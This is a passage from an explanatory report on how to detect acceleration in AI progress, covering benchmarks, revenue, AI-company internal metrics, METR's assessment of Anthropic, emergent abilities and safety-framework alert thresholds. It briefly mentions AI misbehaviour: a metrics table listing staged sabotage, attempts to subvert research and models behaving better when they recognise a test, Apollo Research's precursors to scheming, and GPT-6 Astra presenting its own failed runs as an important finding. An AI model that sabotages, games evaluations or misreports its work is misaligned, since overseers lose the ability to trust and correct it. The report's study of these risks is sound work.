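Much of this gain disappears if both signals make the same mistakes. If the second signal wrongly confirms 70% of the first one's false alarms instead of 38%, precision is only 25%, hardly better than with one signal. The capabilities index and METR's time horizon may well have this problem, since Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Revenue, chip prices and tests on real work have different weaknesses from benchmarks, so they make better second signals.

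It is even harder to tell a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. Todd says that one model above the trend should barely change estimates of the trend, and recommends checking whether the next one or two major releases are above it too. Waiting for those releases adds months to the detection delay.

### Where benchmarks fail

The score equation shows why a benchmark stops being useful once scores approach 100%. With an invented slope of 4, a model that matches the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Half a unit of progress, which takes about 11 months, raises the score to 88%, and another half unit raises it to 98%. After that, even two years of progress arriving at once would add less than two points.

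Benchmark scores often level off below 100% because some of the questions are wrong. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that differences within that range may be noise.

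Harder tests have challenged the best models only briefly. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. These scores are only lower bounds on what the model can do.

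Researchers tend to overestimate the difficulty of a new benchmark because few models do well on it at first. Benchmarks are most informative when models score in the middle of the range. One example is RiemannBench, a test of research mathematics. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities* reports that successive Anthropic models scored 34%, 43% and 55% on it. A monitoring group needs several such benchmarks at any time, with replacements ready.

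Companies can also tune their models to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which AI companies had published results with ten on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. This is mildly reassuring, but a comparison of only 19 benchmarks could easily have missed a moderate effect. Poor test design may be a bigger problem. In October 2026, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and verified only one, judged three to be flawed, and could not get enough information to assess the other four.

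Safeguards also make outside tests harder to interpret. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 to pass some sensitive requests to an older model, and this happened on about 8% of tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Evaluators who used the model through its programming interface got a refusal instead and had to decide whether to count it as a failure. Either way, the result describes the product customers can use and may understate what the underlying model can do. Outsiders could not test the related Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

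Time horizon estimates become extremely uncertain at the top of METR's range, but they don't level off. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers almost four doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run pace. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

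The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. That is trivial compared with what AI companies spend on computing. Finding experienced programmers who can spare a month would be harder.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work show where high-scoring models fall short. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their own organisation and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and the researchers would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about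 them. Newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short.

This kind of test, which scores work by the share of requirements it meets, is good at showing when a model is close to crossing a threshold. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to check and fix it, but once a model reliably meets all of them, an organisation can hand over the task. Epoch AI has already handed over simple charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try, and the researchers then dropped that task from the test. If they keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score could stay flat while AI takes over more of the work, so they should also publish the number of tasks removed.

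### How forecasts have turned out

Forecasters can combine these signals and attach probabilities to them. The Forecasting Research Institute asks the 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what will happen within six months, a year and five years. The questions cover benchmarks as well as wider effects, such as whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI. Cotra values the panel because it records people's reasons along with their predictions, so others can later check whose view of the world was right.

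Cotra placed third among forecasters who tried to predict AI progress during 2025. A high rank shows that a forecaster did better than most other participants, but all of them could still have been wrong in the same direction.

Simple trend lines have tended to slightly underestimate AI progress. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have predicted too little progress over the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because the first reasoning models were just appearing. It is also the relevant case for a warning system, because extending a straight line cannot predict a change in the rate of progress.

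Their forecast from late 2025 can also be roughly checked. Its pace of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model in November 2025 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch AI put at 154, so the forecast for November 2026 was about 167, or 165 to 170 allowing for uncertainty in the pace. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about half a year ahead of the forecast. Part of the difference may come from the index itself, because Gemini 3 Pro's score was uncertain by several points, Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026, and its published score for GPT-6 Astra had risen from 166 to 169 by then.

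Some forecasts are becoming difficult to score. In April 2026, Timothy B. Lee calculated that models would complete 40-hour tasks sometime in 2027 if the time horizon kept doubling every six or seven months. Soon afterwards, Todd estimated from Mythos Preview's results on other tests that it had already reached about 40 hours. If so, the date implied by the trend was at least half a year too late, but METR's tasks were too short to confirm Todd's estimate or rule it out.

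Forecasters also depend on what companies disclose. Lifland and colleagues, for example, changed their dates only after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. A sudden shift among good forecasters is still a useful warning for officials who don't follow the field, since the forecast dates summarize a lot of technical evidence.

### Use and revenue

Revenue is a late signal, but it is hard to fake. Todd prefers it to any benchmark because customers who pay more for AI are probably getting more out of it. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold per year.

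This apparent acceleration could come from adding together two companies that each grow at a steady pace. Todd puts Anthropic's growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. If Anthropic starts with a tenth of the combined revenue and grows tenfold each year while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Analysts should therefore look for an acceleration within each company.

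Growth rates measured over short periods can also mislead. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, which is equivalent to 81-fold growth over a year. Todd doubts that the company could get enough computing power to continue at that rate.

The price of renting AI chips may react sooner than revenue. If AI can do more valuable work, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run it. Rental prices normally fall by about 30% a year as chips improve, but Todd reports that they rose 30% in four months. The cause could be a lasting improvement in AI capability, a temporary rush to use a few popular products, or a shortage of new chips. Neither prices nor revenue can be used to detect a model that its developer has not yet put on sale.

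## Signals that only AI companies can see

When AI starts to speed up AI research, the people doing that research notice first. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and outsiders see what those models helped to achieve only when a later model comes out. Suppose a company's researchers get a much better model in January. They finish the experiments it speeds up in spring, use the results to train a new model over the summer, and release it in October. Ho and colleagues' statistical test would then take another two or three months to detect a doubled pace, so outsiders would learn of the January speedup around the end of the year.

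Without data on unreleased models, outsiders may also mistake an acceleration for a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the underlying pace had not changed, but the scores of Anthropic's internal models don't fit that view. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to 1.9 times.

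Some useful data never become public, such as how a company divides its chips between projects or how often its researchers overrule an AI agent.

### Fourteen things to measure

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Some track how much of the research AI does, and others track the pace of progress or how well people still oversee the work. The table gives one way each metric could mislead, and not all of these warnings come from the paper.

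| Metric | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI R&D tasks | Models are getting closer to doing the work | Tests have clear goals, while real research often doesn't |
| People, AI, and people with AI on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result | The outcome depends on the tasks and on the people's skill |
| Staged sabotage by an AI | How much of it the company's monitoring catches | A model may never try this without instructions |
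| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How closely people need to supervise a model | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Research methods are improving faster | The improvement may come from human ideas |
| Staff surveys | Where AI helps most | People misjudge their own speed |
| AI's part in major decisions | People are handing over judgement | A manager may formally decide but always follow the AI |
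| How researchers spend their time | They are moving from coding to checking | Time spent checking may not be careful checking |
| Defects in AI-made work | Errors are getting past reviewers | Nobody counts the defects that nobody finds |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Models need more supervision | Better detection also raises the count |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | AI is replacing staff | A growing company can automate and hire at once |
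| Division of computing power | AI agents are doing more of the research | The agents may be doing work of little value |
| Computing as a share of R&D spending | Machines are replacing labour | A bigger training run has the same effect |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The company trusts AI with more | Staff may approve requests without reading them |

Test scores can give the earliest warning, because a model can pass a test before anyone trusts it with the work. But most existing tests cover software engineering, and few cover choosing which ideas to pursue. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can see from scores that it is getting closer to automation without learning how far it still has to go.

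Comparing teams is more informative but much more expensive. If AI alone does best, people no longer improve the result. If people working with AI do best, the company still has to find out why. They may be catching the AI's errors or just doing a separate part of the job. Repeating the comparison a year later means recruiting different people, so a change in the result may come from them rather than from the models.

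Spending is easy to count, but computing's share of it can rise without any automation. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers, so that computing is 75% of the total. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 86%, although AI has not replaced anyone. Figures on how the company divides its computing power would help distinguish the two causes, because automation should increase the part that runs the company's own AI agents, while a larger training run should not.

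For this reason, Chan and colleagues want companies to track several metrics together. They would worry more if AI took part in more major decisions and its work also had more defects than if only one of these happened. They also suggest that governments collect the commercially sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration at one company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace, the total would rise by only 20%.

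### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. This share can rise without AI taking over any existing work if the total includes work that nobody would have done without AI. For example, if staff did 100 units of closely supervised work in both months, and AI had added 35 units of clean-up on its own by August, the share would be 26%. A company could avoid this problem by reporting separately on a fixed list of tasks that people did before AI.

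Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in April 2026. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. By May, Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

Anthropic also measures how well Claude does parts of a researcher's job. With each release, it asks the new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The goal and the scoring are fixed in advance, so the results are evidence of how well Claude carries out research, not of how well it chooses what to research.

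To test models' judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what to do next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The 64% figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments when the human had chosen badly. The rise is more informative, though with 129 cases it is only about twice the standard error. It matters because Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals, and those gaps may be what prevents today's models from designing their successors.

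OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of running time, which several agents can accumulate at once. It doesn't mean that researchers got 3.1 times as much done.

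According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents rarely did high-level planning. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its success rates. For example, if 50 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 30 were unclear, the success rate would be 71% without the unclear tasks and could be as low as 50% with them.

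OpenAI's figures for November varied just as much between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. With such different tasks, the average can rise without the agents improving if researchers give them more of the easy ones. OpenAI's 46% also can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, because the companies define the work and the supervision differently.

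### Why activity is not progress

Many of these numbers measure how much AI a company uses. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of its coding agent was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, but use also rose 13-fold in the legal department, whose staff don't develop models. The company's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code, experiments and a version of the capabilities index, and only the index measures whether the models improved. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then, which alone would allow more experiments.

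Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated how much progress might lie behind one activity figure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic itself calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa starts with a standard economic formula:

U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output increases, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the factor by which a researcher's total output increases if AI helps with nothing else. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa had to guess β, and if it were 0.3, U would be about 1.9.

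The estimate of U is much less sensitive to how well code can substitute for a researcher's other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is a poor substitute or a good one. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding over 20 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and that would free a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they would spend more time coding, and a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

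Kwa then adjusts for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, which lowers U to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In a 2025 METR experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain.

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, so the pace of research rises less than their output does. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough rule that the pace is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held constant, the eightfold figure shrinks as follows.

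| | Lines at face value | If AI code is 1.8 times as wordy |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in useful code | 8 | 4.4 |
| Increase in researcher output | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Increase in the pace of research | 1.6 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

These numbers could be too high, because researchers may write code that is hardly useful, or write it because coding has become fun. They could be too low if AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis. Kwa's central estimate of the multiplier on researcher output is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the modelling. Even so, the calculation is a good guide to scale. An eightfold increase in code may mean that research goes only one and a half times as fast.

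### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

A company can easily ask its researchers every month how much faster they work with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The LessWrong user wunan describes an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users with a median of two and a mean above three, so a minority must have given very high answers.

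The question is hard to answer because people have to imagine work they never did. METR tested such estimates between February and June 2025 by randomly assigning experienced open-source developers to do each task with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The models were much weaker then and the developers less used to them, so the slowdown is not a good estimate for Anthropic in 2026. But the experiment shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

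In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the survey's sample size, the framing of the questions, and how finely they distinguished between answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

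Experiments should be better than surveys, but they are becoming harder to run. METR started a larger one with newer tools in August 2025. The following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its data were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not properly time people who ran several agents at once.

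Developers who refuse to join the experiment probably make the measured benefit of AI too small. If half of all developers work twice as fast with AI and refuse to join, while the other half work 1.1 times as fast and agree, the experiment measures a speed-up of 1.1 when the average across all developers is 1.55. The survey answers are probably too high and the experimental results too low, which leaves a wide range in between.

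A staff survey may still be useful for detecting a change. If the same people answer the same question every month and always exaggerate their speed-up by half, a doubling of the true speed-up will still appear as a doubling. But the amount people exaggerate may not stay constant as the models change.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Most of the details here come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also showed them employee surveys, its own analyses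 of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. They did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR compared the growth of Anthropic's version of the capabilities index since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
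|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

An estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models made almost two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis, so the wider range is a better guide to how much is unknown. METR also used evidence that it could not publish. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR's overall estimate that the pace doubled applies only to well-specified tasks and was the judgement of most of the staff who worked on the assessment.

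METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled, an 80% share would mean that other factors alone would have raised it to only 1.2 times its old level. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although they had seen early signs that it might soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year.

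Without inside data, Todd could only guess from the price of Mythos Preview that a very large training run might explain its high score. METR had Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

### How the acceleration could be smaller than it looks

The lower figure for all developers, 1.4, is the most important reason for doubt. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores may be the misleading ones.

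A small error in the scores around the turning point would have a large effect on the measured acceleration. Suppose a company's index rose by 10 points a year for 19 months and then by 19 points in the next year, a ratio of 1.9. If the score at the turning point was two points too low, the true rates were 11.3 points a year before it and 17 after, a ratio of 1.5. METR used many models, so an error in one score would matter less than in this example, but an error common to all the models of that period would not average out.

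The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, in which case part of the acceleration was a return to normal. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. If those factors were one-time improvements, the pace could fall again even if AI helps as much as before.

A doubling on benchmarks may also correspond to a smaller gain in ordinary work. The index covers tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to train a model on, and METR is uncertain how far the result extends to other abilities. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are nearing the maximum, which makes the recent pace harder to measure.

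None of this rules out a larger acceleration. METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low, including the possibility that full automation is closer than it appears.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. That evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not have led to a clear conclusion, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

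The company's reason was that the information could help other developers accelerate. This is a serious argument, since a warning system that spreads research secrets could speed up the progress it is meant to detect, but it applies less well to a confidential disclosure. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

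According to Brinsa, the public text of the August version of Anthropic's risk report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and stated that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but did not show how close it was to two. This mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

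METR took no payment for the assessment, apart from free use of Claude, which it mostly used to analyse data. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. A greater weakness is that METR needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. An inspector with a legal right to the data would not depend on the company's permission.

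## Testing for a capability before a model has it

Measures of overall progress, including the internal ones METR saw at Anthropic, don't show when a model will gain a particular skill, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. Testers who want advance warning have to find early signs of the skill in models that don't have it yet. They can extrapolate from smaller models, test for simpler skills that must come first, or set a warning threshold below the dangerous level.

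### The dispute over emergent abilities

Extrapolation works well for a model's loss, which falls along a smooth curve as developers add training compute, but individual skills improve less predictably. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² calculations, and then scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

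Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that such jumps mostly come from the way researchers score the answers. The probabilities multiply, as in the 32-stage network attack. If a task has L independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, then:

accuracy ≈ pᴸ

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Success per step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
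|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The overall score barely moves while success per step climbs from 50% to 70%, but it rises more than fivefold between 80% and 95%.

Small tests make early progress even harder to detect. A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right completes about one in 1,000 ten-step tasks, so it would score zero on a test of 100 such tasks about nine times out of ten. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more arithmetic problems, even the small models scored above chance. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also looked at the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules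 that give no credit for a near miss.

Wei and colleagues had already considered all-or-nothing scoring as an explanation for sudden jumps and thought it incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an answer. *Schaeffer* instead scored the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer, and this made LaMDA's jumps disappear on several tasks. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports Wei and colleagues, reporting that the jump remained under the same kind of scoring on MMLU and another exam-style benchmark. All-or-nothing scoring probably explains many sudden jumps, but not all of them.

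The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. An attacker, for example, either gets into a network or doesn't. This score is also hard to predict, even from good data. If testers expect the next model to complete each of a task's ten steps with a probability of 93%, give or take two points, its chance of completing the whole task could be anywhere from 39% to 60%. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, was therefore too optimistic in presenting the mirage argument as a sign that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable.

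### How well small models predict large ones

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved predictably as loss fell. They did on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose before falling, fluctuated too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

The trend for a single task could also change with the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's models followed a smooth curve and another's did not, although the groups differed only in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues drew on just two projects, both with fairly small models, and think better techniques might make prediction more reliable. For now, a smooth trend on one test doesn't guarantee one on a similar test.

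Newer methods have smaller errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict how scores will develop from the past scores of many open models. Its predictions for 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. But a low average can hide a large error on a task where the score jumps, which is the error that matters most for a warning. Errors of 1.5 points on 65 tasks and 34 points on the one that jumped would still average 1.99.

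Researchers can also get more information from each small model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that can measure success rates too low for short tests to register, such as one in 1,000. These measurements make the chance of solving a task predictable from small models.

Chance in training limits how well anyone can forecast when a model will gain a capability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten models of each size that differed only in their random starting values. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models learned it at two of the larger sizes, but some of the smallest never did, and the skill appeared at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. A company that trains one small model to preview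 a large one may therefore get an unlucky run and conclude that a skill is further away than it is.

### Fine-tuning a weak model to preview a strong one

All these methods struggle when every existing model is still guessing, because a row of identical scores has no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way around this. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. They showed that it makes a skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples move the starting point further. Their method has four steps:

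1. Save copies of a small model at several stages of its training, all of them too weak to do the task.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss at which scores start to rise above chance.
4. Extend the pattern back to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

They describe scores with a flat line that bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

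L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, and A sets how fast scores rise after the bend. E is the loss at which the skill appears. It depends on the number of examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fit k, α and C to the fine-tuned models. They then set D to the number of examples in a prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should gain the skill without fine-tuning.

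"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" uses fine-tuned smaller models to predict the loss at which larger models will start to beat chance on a task. The method was tested on four benchmarks where larger open models already did, and each prediction was within 0.1 units of the true loss. In some cases, the smaller models had used only a quarter of the training compute needed to reach that point. But these results are hindcasts, because the method was developed on skills that had already appeared. It also predicts only when a model will beat chance, and a dangerous level of skill may come much later. The method needs a few hundred good training examples, which are hard to find for something like a new kind of cyberattack, and fine-tuning a model on such examples could itself create a dangerous model.

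### Skills that have to come first

A precursory capability is a simpler skill that a model must have before it can have a more dangerous one. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes arranging these skills in zones according to how close they are to an unacceptable risk. Its example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. The institutes would alert each other, and would more strictly protect information about precursors in the zones closer to the risk.

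Apollo Research's scheme could give warning well before a model reached the danger level, but it proposes an order of skills without estimating how much time passes between zones. Testing for a precursor skill is also more useful for ruling out danger than for predicting it. If a dangerous capability requires the skill, a model without the skill can't have that capability, but a model with it may still lack the other skills required.

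An experiment in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* shows that a single precursor can mislead. An internal circuit had been a good warning sign in other runs, but in a specially designed artificial language it was also useful for a different purpose. In ten runs on this language, the capability was blocked. The circuit still formed in all ten, so an alarm based on it alone would have been false every time. A rule that combined the circuit with other parts of the same mechanism raised no false alarms.

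People can also be wrong about what a capability requires. Wei and colleagues describe a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a design that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, after training with about eight times as much compute as the largest GPT-3 model. Anyone who had treated the new design as a precursor to the skill would have missed its arrival.

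Asking many experts may reduce such errors. In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone propose that experts list milestones in AI progress, then together map which milestones make others possible. Milestones that make several others possible become "canaries", the ones most worth watching. For example, experts might decide that long cyberattacks, independent research and running a business all require a model to notice and correct its own mistakes. Error correction would then be a canary for all three.

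In an initial trial, Cremer and Whittlestone used the method to identify canaries for high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Such a map gives the expected order of events, but no dates. It also depends on experts understanding what causes progress. The word-meaning test is a reason to keep checking for the dangerous skill directly, even when a canary has not yet appeared.

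### How far below the danger level to set the alert

AI companies use a similar idea in their safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities each company considers dangerous and how it tests for them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such a framework. An alert has to be set far enough below the dangerous level of capability that a model won't reach that level before the company can run its next test and respond.

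The alert thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google doesn't give a figure for this safety buffer, but says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. It runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions if they have improved enough to matter. The time between assessments therefore varies with the release schedule.

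Anthropic's policy used to require tests that left a buffer for a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). It relied on rough predictions instead. At the same time, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because a tight schedule led to rushed, lower-quality testing. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable.

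As a precaution, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework* when tests could not rule this out. It did so in August 2026 with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out the framework's highest level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself. Earlier models had been one level lower. The public had some warning because Astra had not yet been released, but OpenAI's staff were already working with it.

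Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) gives a clearer numerical margin. The research group considers it dangerous for AI to triple the pace of software progress, meaning progress that doesn't come from extra computing power, and sets the warning level at double the pace. Companies would measure the pace every two months and raise the alarm after three years' worth of progress in 18 months, if AI was plausibly the cause.

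This works for a gradual acceleration, but Forethought warns that it fails for a sudden one. If the pace of progress tripled overnight, the 18-month window would still contain mostly slow months, so the alarm would come nine months later. For cases where AI is very likely the cause, Forethought suggests a faster rule, which raises the alarm if a year's worth of progress happens in six months. That would cut the delay to three months, but the alarm would still come after the danger level was reached. Forethought therefore wants a separate test of whether AI can do about ten research tasks by itself. A model that failed at least half of them would be very unlikely to triple the pace.

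### When a six-month interval becomes too long

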